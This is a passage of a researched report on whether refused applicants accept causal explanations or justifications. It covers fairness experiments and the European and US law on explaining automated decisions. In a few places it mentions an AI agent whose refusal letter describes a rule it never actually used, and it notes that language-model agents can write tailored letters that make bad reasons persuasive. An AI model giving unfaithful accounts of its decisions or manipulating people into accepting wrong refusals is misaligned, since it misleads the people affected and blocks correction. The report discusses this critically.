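If the clinic's letter persuades D that the refusal was fair, D will probably never ask to see the attendance record. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how the reasons people receive affect whether they accept bad news, first from managers and later from software. People usually accept bad news more readily when they are given reasons, and specific reasons help more than vague ones. But few experiments compare a justification with a causal explanation. It also isn't obvious that an office should want people to accept its refusals, since some will be mistakes.

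### Bad news from managers

In *Interactional Fairness Judgments*, Bies and Shapiro (1987) used two experiments and a survey to test "causal accounts", their term for claims that circumstances made the decider less responsible for what happened. A causal explanation, as this report defines it, need not lessen the decider's responsibility and might show that the decider was entirely to blame.

In the first experiment, 56 business students acted as arbitrators in a dispute at a consumer products company. An assistant manager had developed a promotion plan, but his boss got the credit. Half the students also read a memo from a colleague, who thought the boss had called the plan his own only to show his support for it. On a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 9 (very fair), these students rated the boss's treatment of the assistant manager at 3.7 on average, compared with 2.3 for the other students.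 Even with the memo, the average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 5.

Another experiment was closer to the allocation of scarce resources. Bies and Shapiro asked 87 students with jobs to imagine that they had requested a budget of $205,000, or proposed a sale of that size, and received only $145,000. Some read a letter explaining that two customers had cut their orders, so the company had capped new spending. On a fairness scale from 3 to 27, the explanation raised the average rating from 14.4 to 18.4 for the budget and from 15.2 to 19.0 for the sale.

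The students also rated how adequate the explanation was. Once Bies and Shapiro took these ratings into account, it made no further difference whether the letter contained an explanation. An explanation apparently worked only if people found it convincing.

In the survey, Bies and Shapiro asked 102 people to describe a real occasion when their boss had turned down a proposal or request. The adequacy of the boss's explanation accounted for 69% of the variation in how fairly people felt the boss had treated them. Whether the boss had blamed outside circumstances accounted for almost none of it. However, people rated both the explanation and the treatment from memory, and someone who liked their boss might have rated both highly, so the 69% probably overstates the explanations' effect.

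### Excuses and justifications

Research on fairness at work distinguishes excuses from justifications. A manager who gives an excuse plays down their responsibility for a decision, usually by citing outside causes, while one who gives a justification accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right. *Sex-based promotion decisions and interactional fairness* (Bobocel and Farrell, 1996) makes the same distinction but calls excuses "causal" accounts and justifications "ideological" accounts.

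Shaw, Wild and Colquitt's *To justify or excuse?* (2003) combined results from 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, withdrew or retaliated. Explanations helped more after bad outcomes than good ones, and excuses helped more than justifications. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press report on the research, employees were about 43% less likely to retaliate after an unpleasant decision if they got an adequate explanation, but an inadequate one could be worse than none.

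Customers may react similarly. In *Explanations*, a study of how firms respond when their service fails, excuses and apologies satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was good.

It is tempting to conclude from this that refused applicants would prefer causal explanations to justifications. But an excuse is a special kind of causal account, as three possible sentences from the clinic show:

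- An excuse: "Two of our doctors are ill, so we had only three appointments this week."
- A justification: "We gave the last appointment to a patient who was more likely to attend, because nobody else can use a missed appointment."
- A causal explanation: "Our system predicted that you were unlikely to attend, which lowered your score."

The excuse explains why appointments were scarce, but not why C got one and D didn't. The causal explanation tells D what made the difference, but it doesn't reduce the clinic's blame and seems to put some on D. People who accept the excuse might well resent the causal explanation, so the research on excuses cannot show how D would react to it.

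Software also creates a new excuse. A clinic could truthfully write that "the computer decided" without mentioning the manager who set the weights. Bies and Shapiro warn that people who discover an excuse was false are likely to become angry and mistrustful, and that leaders who keep making excuses may lose support.

### Reasons with nothing in them

If people hardly think about the reasons they hear, almost any reason should satisfy them. In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". The reason added nothing, since everyone there had to make copies. When the request was small, it worked about as well as a real reason, such as being in a rush. When the request was larger, it worked no better than giving no reason.

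A refusal usually matters more to people than a short wait at a photocopier, and Bies and Shapiro doubt that people take explanations of bad news so mindlessly. The best test of this for public decisions is Henning and Langenbach's *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024). They showed refusal letters to 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population aged 18 to 69 on age, gender and education. Each person read about three applicants: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place and a graduate who wanted to do a master's degree.

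Henning and Langenbach varied the reasons in the letters and whether a person or software had made the decision. Participants rated how fair the outcome and the applicant's treatment were from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings for each letter. The table describes the letters to the mother, Ms L, and shows how much each type of letter raised the ratings across all three cases, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

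| Letter | What it told Ms L | Rise when a person decided | Rise when software decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reason | The office had followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depended on what the chosen daycares could offer near her home on the date she wanted | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The general rule, and that she could have had an offer if she had considered daycares further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
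| Causal | The general rule, and that the daycares she had chosen had no places left | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Even the empty reason, which was only that the office had followed the rules, as any office should, raised the ratings. Its effect was nearly half that of the causal letter when a person had made the decision, and about a quarter when software had.

The reasons specific to the applicant worked best overall, and they also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Without reasons, participants rated human decisions about 0.6 of a point fairer than automated ones, but with a causal or counterfactual letter the difference was only about 0.2.

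The university case was an exception. The empty reason raised the ratings by 0.51, while the actual admission criteria raised them by only 0.17. When a person had made the decision, participants rated the empty reason as highly as the reasons specific to the applicant. Henning and Langenbach suggest that length may be the cause, since the university's criteria took much longer to read than the other two rules, but the experiment can't confirm this. An office that chose its letters by these ratings could end up removing the criteria an applicant needs to check the decision.

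This experiment also comes close to comparing a causal explanation with a justification, but the "causal" letter to Ms L was both. The daycares were full, which explains why she got no place and is also a good reason for not offering her one. The letter left out how the office had chosen the children who did get places, which a parent in her position might most want to dispute.

### Explaining a computer's decision

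Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation. In one of their cases, an insurer's software denied its cheapest rate to a driver called Sarah. She might get any of the following:

- a feature attribution
- a counterfactual explanation
- a comparison with a similar customer, Claire, who had an accident the next year
- statistics on how often people of her age, gender or occupation got the cheaper rate

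In the main experiment, 325 people in the UK read 12 such cases involving loans, promotions, insurance and frozen bank accounts. Each person saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The style made little difference. For loans, it accounted for about 3% of the variation in how fair people thought the process was, and most other comparisons between styles showed no reliable effect.

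Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant. The style now accounted for about 8% of the variation in how fair the loan process seemed, and people responded worst to the comparison with a similar customer. But refused applicants usually get only one letter, so the smaller effect is probably a better guide to how they would react.

All four styles describe the decision or give statistics about it, and none includes an argument that the insurer was right to consider, say, how often Sarah drove at night. Some of the 19 people Binns and colleagues interviewed supplied such arguments themselves. One reasoned that a driver who breaks the speed limit breaks the law, and so doesn't meet the standard for the cheapest insurance. But another participant complained that the software was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage". This suggests that people may accept a causal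 explanation as a justification if they can easily think of a defence for using the factor it mentions. This might happen with attendance in D, since most people can see why a clinic would want to avoid empty slots.

Other researchers have studied loans. Schoeffer and colleagues found that the more an explanation told people, the better informed they thought the applicant was. Merely listing the facts the lender had considered made no difference. But Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) report in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that explanations also led people to question how the lender used those facts.

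High scores in such studies can be weak evidence that a system is fair or trustworthy. In *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), Schoeffer and colleagues asked people whether they had enough information to judge if the procedures were "fair or unfair". Someone could strongly agree that they did because the letter had convinced them that the procedures were unfair. The researchers also asked whether the system was trustworthy, but people's answers can't show whether it deserved their trust.

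Yurrita and colleagues separately varied three things that offices tend to offer together. They told 267 people about Kim, whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The versions differed in whether the bank explained the refusal, whether an employee checked decisions the software was unsure about, and whether Kim could appeal. The explanation combined a feature attribution with counterfactuals.

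| What the bank offered | Main result |
|---|---|
| An explanation | Accounted for 22% of the variation in how well informed people thought Kim was, after allowing for the other factors |
| An appeal | Accounted for 14% of the variation in how fair people thought the process was, after allowing for the other factors |
| A human check | No detectable effect on how fair people thought the process was |

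People's overall fairness ratings depended more on the process than on the information. A one-point rise in the process rating went with a rise of 0.87 in the overall rating, compared with 0.27 for information. A bank that wanted Kim to feel fairly treated might therefore do better to offer a proper appeal than to write a better paragraph about credit scores.

However, Kim never appealed, so participants were judging only the promise of an appeal. A bank could earn the same ratings with an appeal process that never changed a decision. Even with an appeal available, participants didn't think Kim had much of a voice. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could object and send more information, and −0.65 if a new person would review the case.

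Explanations seemed to most impress people who knew little about AI. Yurrita and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs confirming. If it is right, explanations could have the most effect on the people least able to judge them.

Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people about a refused home loan. The most popular explanation was the combination that Kim got, which 43% preferred overall. But when asked what they would want to challenge, 28 of the 58 mentioned the factors the bank used or the weight it gave them. An explanation like Kim's would give those weights but not justify them.

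### What a direct test would compare

To compare justifications with causal explanations properly, researchers would have to send people the same refusal with different accounts. For the clinic, one letter could give D's scores and the weights. Another could argue that attendance should count, without revealing D's scores. A third could do both, and a fourth could give no reason. The letters would need to be about equally long and clear, or people might prefer one just because it was shorter or clearer.

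Some recent research addresses different questions. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate cancer-prediction systems whose accuracy differed by racial group. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people make parole decisions, and found that participants' decisions were less biased when they were warned about an AI system's possible bias than when they decided unaided. This finding is useful for designing systems, but it concerns the people who make decisions rather than those they refuse.

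The refusals in the experiments above also had fixed wording. An agent with a language model can write each applicant a different letter, mention whatever they seem to care about and answer their objections. This could make a good reason clearer, but it could also make a bad one more persuasive, as critics of computer-written justifications fear. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much the choice between justification and causal explanation matters when an agent tailors its letters.

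### The account and the outcome

People tend to think a decision is fairer when they get what they wanted. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with five styles of explanation, one of which reported the results of an audit. The explanations generally improved people's understanding, but their views of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation.

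An office that ignores the effect of refusal itself could misread its own surveys. Suppose a clinic sends long explanations to patients it refuses and one-line confirmations to everyone else, then asks all of them how fairly they were treated. The refused patients will probably give lower ratings, but mainly because they didn't get an appointment. To measure the explanations' effect, the clinic would have to randomly assign different letters to refused patients and compare only those patients' ratings.

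Henning and Langenbach, Binns and colleagues, and Yurrita and colleagues all avoided the problem by making every case a refusal. Binns and colleagues also chose refusals because people care more about fair procedures when the outcome is bad, citing Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996). But experiments with only refusals can't show how much a good letter makes up for losing. Ms L still has nowhere to leave her daughter, even though a rise of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale is large for a few sentences.

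Ms L, Kim and Sarah are fictional. The people who rated their treatment had lost nothing and knew only what the researchers had told them. A real applicant has more at stake, which might make any reason harder to accept, but also knows things that an outside reader couldn't. If a letter wrongly said that D had missed two appointments, D would see the error at once, but a stranger would probably find the reason convincing.

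Henning and Langenbach's results contain a small sign that people closer to a case judge it differently. Participants with children rated the daycare refusal 0.15 of a point less fair than those without. But people with more experience of daycare allocation rated it fairer, so being closer to a decision doesn't always make people more critical of it.

Bies and Shapiro's survey is the exception, because its participants had really lost something, but it relied on their memories and didn't assign explanations at random. The rejected French students' dissatisfaction was also real, but that study had no comparison group. The experiments are therefore good evidence that wording changes how onlookers judge a refusal, but weaker evidence of how much it changes the reaction of the person refused.

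### Whether acceptance is a good aim

There are good reasons to want people to accept decisions. Henning and Langenbach cite research showing that people are more willing to obey the law and cooperate with officials when they think procedures are fair. They also think that treating people in a way the public sees as fair has value in itself. An applicant who accepts a correct refusal can stop worrying about it and look for help elsewhere, and the office can spend its time on people who have a case.

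But when applicants accept a wrong refusal, the mistake is likely to go uncorrected. Binns and colleagues warn that a style of explanation might artificially raise people's sense of justice by exploiting their biases. They tested only how explanations affected people's perceptions and set aside whether an explanation matched how a model worked, so a completely untrue letter could do very well in such a test.

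Refused applicants also want more than satisfaction. In Yurrita, Verma and colleagues' *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), people subject to automated decisions asked for help understanding and contesting them, and for a clear account of who was responsible. A refusal letter that provided all this might leave some people less content than a soothing one would.

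An office that chooses between refusal letters by counting acceptances could choose the wrong one. In an invented example, an office makes 1,000 refusals, 900 correct and 100 wrong, and can send either letter X or letter Y. With letter X, people accept 80% of correct refusals and 75% of wrong ones. With letter Y, they accept 65% of correct refusals and 30% of wrong ones.

| | Letter X | Letter Y |
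|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals that people accept | 720 | 585 |
| Wrong refusals that people accept | 75 | 30 |
| All refusals that people accept | 795 | 615 |
| Correct refusals that people don't accept | 180 | 315 |
| Wrong refusals that people don't accept | 25 | 70 |

An office that wanted to maximize acceptance would choose X, which persuades 180 more people than Y. But X hardly helps people tell a correct refusal from a wrong one. They accept both at almost the same rate, so X persuades them mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the decision was right. With Y, the two acceptance rates differ by 35 percentage points.

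If everyone who doesn't accept a refusal asks for a review, and the reviewers always reach the right answer, the office corrects 25 mistakes with letter X and 70 with letter Y. The main argument for Y is that 45 more people get what they should have had in the first place.

A drawback of Y is that 135 more people challenge correct refusals. They spend time on a hopeless appeal and may stay angry after losing it. The office must do 180 more reviews in total. At 15 minutes each, these take 45 hours, or one hour for each extra mistake it corrects. That seems well worth it for a home or a course of treatment, though perhaps not for something trivial.

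The balance depends on how often the office is wrong. If e is the share of refusals that are mistakes, the number of extra challenges to correct refusals for each extra mistake that Y brings to light is:

0.15 × (1 − e) ÷ (0.45 × e)

This gives 3 if one refusal in ten is wrong and 33 if one in a hundred is wrong, at which point X starts to look more reasonable. An office that rarely makes mistakes gains less from a letter that helps people find them, but it can't know its mistakes are rare if its letters discourage people from reporting them.

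Many people who don't accept a refusal never challenge it. They may be too ill or too busy, or sure they will lose. If only half of them asked for a review under either letter, reviews would uncover about 22 extra mistakes under Y instead of 45. So the office would need to make reviews easy to request as well as choose a better letter.

A letter with Y's pattern would probably need to include something people could check, such as the two appointments D supposedly missed. The clinic's second letter gives D and E nothing to check, so their reactions to it can differ only because of what they already know or how they feel.

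The experiments on perceived fairness can't show which real letters behave like X and which like Y. Henning and Langenbach, Binns and colleagues, and Yurrita and colleagues varied the accounts people received, but not whether the refusals were correct. Researchers could vary both by planting errors in some of the files and giving participants the facts needed to notice them.

An office could learn the same thing from its own cases by sending each refused applicant one of the two letters at random, then having someone check a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody challenged. It could then work out separately how often people accepted correct refusals and wrong ones. If it reviewed only the cases where people complained, it would miss the 75 people who believed letter X and didn't complain.

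## What the law requires a refusal to say

Laws require offices to give "reasons", "grounds" or "meaningful information", but seldom specify whether that means a justification or a causal explanation, so courts and regulators have to decide. What D can demand depends on which country the clinic is in, whether it is a public body, and how much of the decision its software made.

### European data protection law

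Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matter most here. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An office may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. It must then offer safeguards, including a chance to involve a human and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for the data an office holds about them. If the office makes automated decisions of this kind, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

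Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in a recital, a part of the law's preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that academics argued for years over whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has since settled much of the argument in two cases about credit scores.

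The first was the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

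The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the CJEU had accepted SCHUFA's argument that it had not made the decision, nobody would have had to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would have owed no explanation, and lenders generally can't give one because they don't know how the agency calculates its scores.

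The ruling matters whenever several organisations contribute to an allocation. If a company sold the clinic a complete ranking and the staff simply followed it, the company would probably have to explain the ranking. It is less clear what a company would have to explain if it supplied only the attendance forecast. The forecast determined whether C or D got an appointment, but A would have got one whatever the forecast was.

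D might also have trouble showing that Article 22 applies, since a court could decide that waiting another week does not affect a patient significantly enough. If it does apply, the clinic may use urgency scores in an automated decision only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law, because the scores are health data.

### A score that contradicted the refusal

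In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which could hardly explain why the phone company had considered her too great a risk.

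An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough, even though CK had learned nothing new from it. CK went back to court, where an expert advised the judges that she needed to see her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert said the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

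The CJEU, by contrast, held that people are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used, and an office must provide it even if its system is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the firm's real profile of CK differed from the score it had sent her, it would have to explain the difference.

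The words "actually applied" make this a requirement for a faithful causal explanation. The clinic's second letter would fail because the agent never used the rule it describes. It would fail even for E, whose refusal was right. The first letter comes much closer because it names the factors and the one that counted against D, but it may also need to say how the agent combined them.

The judgment doesn't require the clinic to persuade D that attendance should count. But the GDPR also requires offices to process data fairly, to use no more than they need, and to be able to show that they do both. The clinic might therefore have to justify the forecast to a regulator while owing D only a causal explanation. Gillis and Simons recommend something close to this.

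National law can go further. The German law in the SCHUFA case allowed credit scoring only if a scientifically recognised method showed that the data were relevant to the prediction, and if the data did not consist solely of addresses. It therefore required a justification of the scoring rule, though the German court doubted that the law was compatible with the GDPR.

For D, the most useful part of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment may be the court's remark that the right to check one's data comes from the opening words of Article 15, which give people access to their own data whether or not a computer made the decision. D could use this right to obtain the attendance record, find the two cancelled appointments and have the clinic correct them. But D has to ask for the record, and nothing in the second letter suggests that it matters. The GDPR also required the clinic to tell D about the automated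 decision-making when it collected the data.

### Secrets and other people's files

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a firm that makes this claim must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because the regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case.

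The same procedure covers other people's personal data. If D challenged the ranking, a regulator could compare D's file with C's without showing C's to D. That would solve the privacy problem that comparative refusals create, but it would be too slow for D, who needs an appointment this month. The CJEU sent CK's case back to Austria more than five years after she first won there.

*Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš's commentary on the judgment, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions. The court made clear that explanations must help people contest a decision, but it also excluded in-depth technical information and added a burdensome balancing procedure. This criticism is strongest when the model is faulty. CK could learn that a different address would have helped her but still be unable to test whether addresses predict unpaid phone bills.

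Regulators have begun to enforce these duties. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from people with good credit and the company did not properly explain why. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, concludes that companies need both a legal basis for automated decisions and a transparent procedure.

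### The new rule for European lenders

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, is more specific. It covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by arguing that an employee made the final decision, as it might try to do under the GDPR.

Applicants can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. Applicants can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

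Górski reads this as a right to a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. He notes that the lender must explain the significance and effects of the system's logic, which a list of weights would not do. He also relies on European guidelines on the GDPR, which use similar language. They advise offices to state which categories of data they used, why they consider those categories pertinent, and why a profile is relevant to the decision. An office that explains why data are pertinent has begun to justify using them. According to Górski, Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification when software processes the data.

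His practical argument is that applicants can't do much with technical explanations. A study by State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2026) supports this. The legal experts in the study found the explanations they saw hard to understand and lacking in information. A refused borrower would probably struggle with them too.

Courts have often read the GDPR more narrowly. Górski reports that the Amsterdam appeal court required a company to disclose only the overall weights of its factors across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. On that reading, D would learn from the clinic that attendance has a weight of 0.1, but not that it decided D's case. Other courts have held that applicants need not receive enough information to recalculate their scores. The Amsterdam and Austrian rulings came before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. That judgment makes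 it harder to defend an account that leaves out how the system reached the applicant's own result.

There is still a good case against reading a duty to justify into the GDPR. Article 15 concerns the logic a system used, and the CJEU asked for the principles "actually applied", not a defence of them. Private companies can generally choose their customers without justifying each choice, as long as they obey other laws, such as those against discrimination. A court that turned a right to information into a right to good reasons would change that freedom without a legislative vote. Górski himself notes that some people call such readings "creative".

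The broad reading is more convincing for the credit directive, because the applicant can demand an explanation of the whole assessment, and the logic is only one part of that. Article 18(3) also requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and only what is necessary and proportionate. A lender that scored people on their spelling would have trouble explaining its assessment without saying why spelling was relevant. Even on this reading, the lender must give the causal explanation as well as the justification. The CJEU has not yet ruled on the point.

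Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) examined European law on fiduciary duties, data protection, and product safety and liability, and concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties. A bank could therefore satisfy one law with an explanation that would be inadequate under another. They also found that existing explanation methods did not fully meet these requirements, particularly the requirement that an explanation correctly describe the model.

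### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It applies when an office bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring, university admissions and deciding who is eligible for public benefits or healthcare. The office must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

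The right covers decisions in which a person had the final say, if they relied on the system. This would include decisions by the loan officers whom Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine reading a second model's arguments. The officer's own reasons would probably be among the "main elements of the decision", so the bank would have to give those reasons and describe what the software did.

It is less clear whether "main elements" includes the justification for the rule, and the courts will have to decide that. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) observes that explanations in law may go beyond causal accounts. An office could comply most safely by stating the factors that decided the case, the rule that made them relevant and the part people played.

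The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Austria's social ministry gave consumers in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). Six days before that date, an amending law called the AI Omnibus came into force. It delayed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, but the right is in Article 86, in a later chapter, so the new date does not clearly cover it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* nevertheless treats the right as taking practical effect from the later date. That seems sensible, because the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, but it is unsettled whether an applicant can invoke Article 86 today.

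Even when it fully applies, Article 86 may add little for many people. It covers only cases where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that credit applicants will have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive instead. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the right to remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 could matter most for decisions like the one in the Medicare pilot, where neither the software nor the clinician decides alone.

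### What American lenders must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused borrowers to specific reasons. The lender must give the reasons in its notice or tell applicants they can ask for them. It must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and can't say only that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. *Towards algorithm auditing* notes that scoring firms such as FICO comply by supplying reasons, generally no more than four.

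Regulation B is the clearest example of a law that requires a causal explanation without a justification. Its official commentary says that a lender's reasons for a refusal must relate to factors its system actually scored, and that the lender can't leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application. If the same rule applied to the clinic, it could give "predicted attendance" as its whole reason for refusing D.

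The commentary also allows more than one way to identify the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. At the clinic, D's waiting time counts against D only in the comparison with all five patients. If the clinic used that comparison, it could list "waiting time" as a reason, even though D had waited longer than the patient who got the last appointment.

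The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, once gave lenders guidance on applying these rules to AI. In 2022 it told them they could not justify leaving out a reason by saying their model was too complex to explain. The next year it warned them against picking the closest reason from a sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of what they bought should describe the purchases in more detail than "purchasing history".

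The bureau withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, so lenders no longer have its view of how specific the reasons for a refusal must be. The duty in Regulation B still stands, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, so a lender that uses an opaque model must still find out and disclose the specific reasons.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering jobs, housing, healthcare and other important decisions as well as loans. The original version required an office to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, explain how far and in what way AI had contributed, and list the kinds of data the system had used and their sources. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. D would have learned about the attendance record from such a notice without having to ask. The state has since amended the law through SB 26-189,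 which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so these requirements may have changed.

### Older duties on public bodies

Governments had to give people reasons for decisions long before they used software to make them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York residents challenged the city's practice of stopping their welfare payments before giving them a full hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to due process required a hearing first. Officials had to tell people why they planned to stop the payments and let them respond to the evidence. The decision-maker then had to rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, state the reasons for the decision and indicate which evidence supported it.

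This standard requires both a justification and a causal explanation. The legal rules show why the evidence justifies stopping the payments, and the decision-maker must say which evidence actually led to the result. An official who decided on a hunch and then found a legal rule to support the decision would violate the standard.

*Goldberg* concerned people already receiving benefits, and applicants for a scarce, discretionary place have a weaker claim. But courts have applied similar principles to some applicants too. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), Indiana's supreme court held that the "failure to cooperate" notices from the state's automated welfare system violated due process because they did not explain the refusals adequately.

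Due process can also require access to a system's workings. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) cites a dispute over software that rated teachers. The judge was concerned that teachers could not defend their rights without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions behind their ratings. That is far more technical detail than the CJEU thinks an individual needs. However, the judge was only deciding whether the teachers' claim could go to trial.

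In a Wisconsin criminal case, however, Górski recounts that the courts let a company keep secret how its software predicted reoffending, partly because the judge had separate reasons for the sentence. Those reasons could justify the sentence without any account of the software. When an agent decides alone, there are no separate reasons unless somebody adds them afterwards.

European administrative law resembles *Goldberg*. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) says that public authorities must give all the factual and legal grounds for a decision, a stronger duty than private firms usually have. This lets people understand the decision and act on it, and lets a reviewing body check that it was legal. If the clinic is public, it would have to tell D about the attendance forecast and identify the rule that allowed it to use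 one. There might be no such rule, since the clinic's published rule mentions only urgency and waiting time.

Under South Africa's Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, if an authority fails to give adequate reasons when someone properly asks for them, a court reviewing the decision must presume that it was made without good reason, unless the authority proves otherwise. In *Phambili Fisheries* (2003), a dispute over fishing quotas, the Supreme Court of Appeal said that adequate reasons should allow disappointed applicants to understand why they lost, even if they disagree, and to judge whether a mistake of fact or law is worth challenging.

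### Why the law wants reasons

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask what legal systems gain from requiring reasons. They identify four purposes:

- to make decision-makers choose more carefully and fairly
- to help people challenge decisions
- to respect the people on both sides as capable of reasoning
- to strengthen the decision-maker's authority, partly by making decisions easier to accept

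Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations generated by software serve only the last of these well. A judge who has to write an opinion may notice that the argument doesn't work and change the ruling, but a scoring model doesn't revise its decision when software generates an explanation for it. Explanation tools also seldom produce what lawyers would call an explanation, so they do little to help someone prepare a challenge. They can still make people accept a decision, and a company or a language model could exploit that. The researchers conclude that a right to an explanation may sometimes do people more harm than good.

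This is a fair warning about letters a program writes to satisfy readers, but people still design the system and choose its rule. A manager who had to defend a weight of 0.1 in writing might choose it more carefully, or notice that the agent was not following the published rule. D could also use a truthful letter, even one drafted by software, and the attendance record to prepare a challenge.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues treat an explanation as one part of a justification. This fits courts and public authorities, whose stated grounds are supposed to be the ones that decided the case. Rules for private companies more often require only the causal explanation. As written, none of the rules in the table would let an office rely solely on a good argument that played no part in its decision.

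| Rule | What the office must provide | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | On request, the procedure and principles actually applied | Causal explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | On request, an explanation of the assessment, including its logic and effects | Causal explanation, plus a justification on Górski's reading |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Causal explanation, possibly both |
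| European duties on public authorities | All the factual and legal grounds for the decision | Both |
| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons | Causal explanation |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024, since amended | The principal reasons, the AI system's contribution and the data it used | Causal explanation |
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Reasons under the legal rules, and the evidence relied on | Both |
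| South Africa's Promotion of Administrative Justice Act | On request, adequate reasons | Both |
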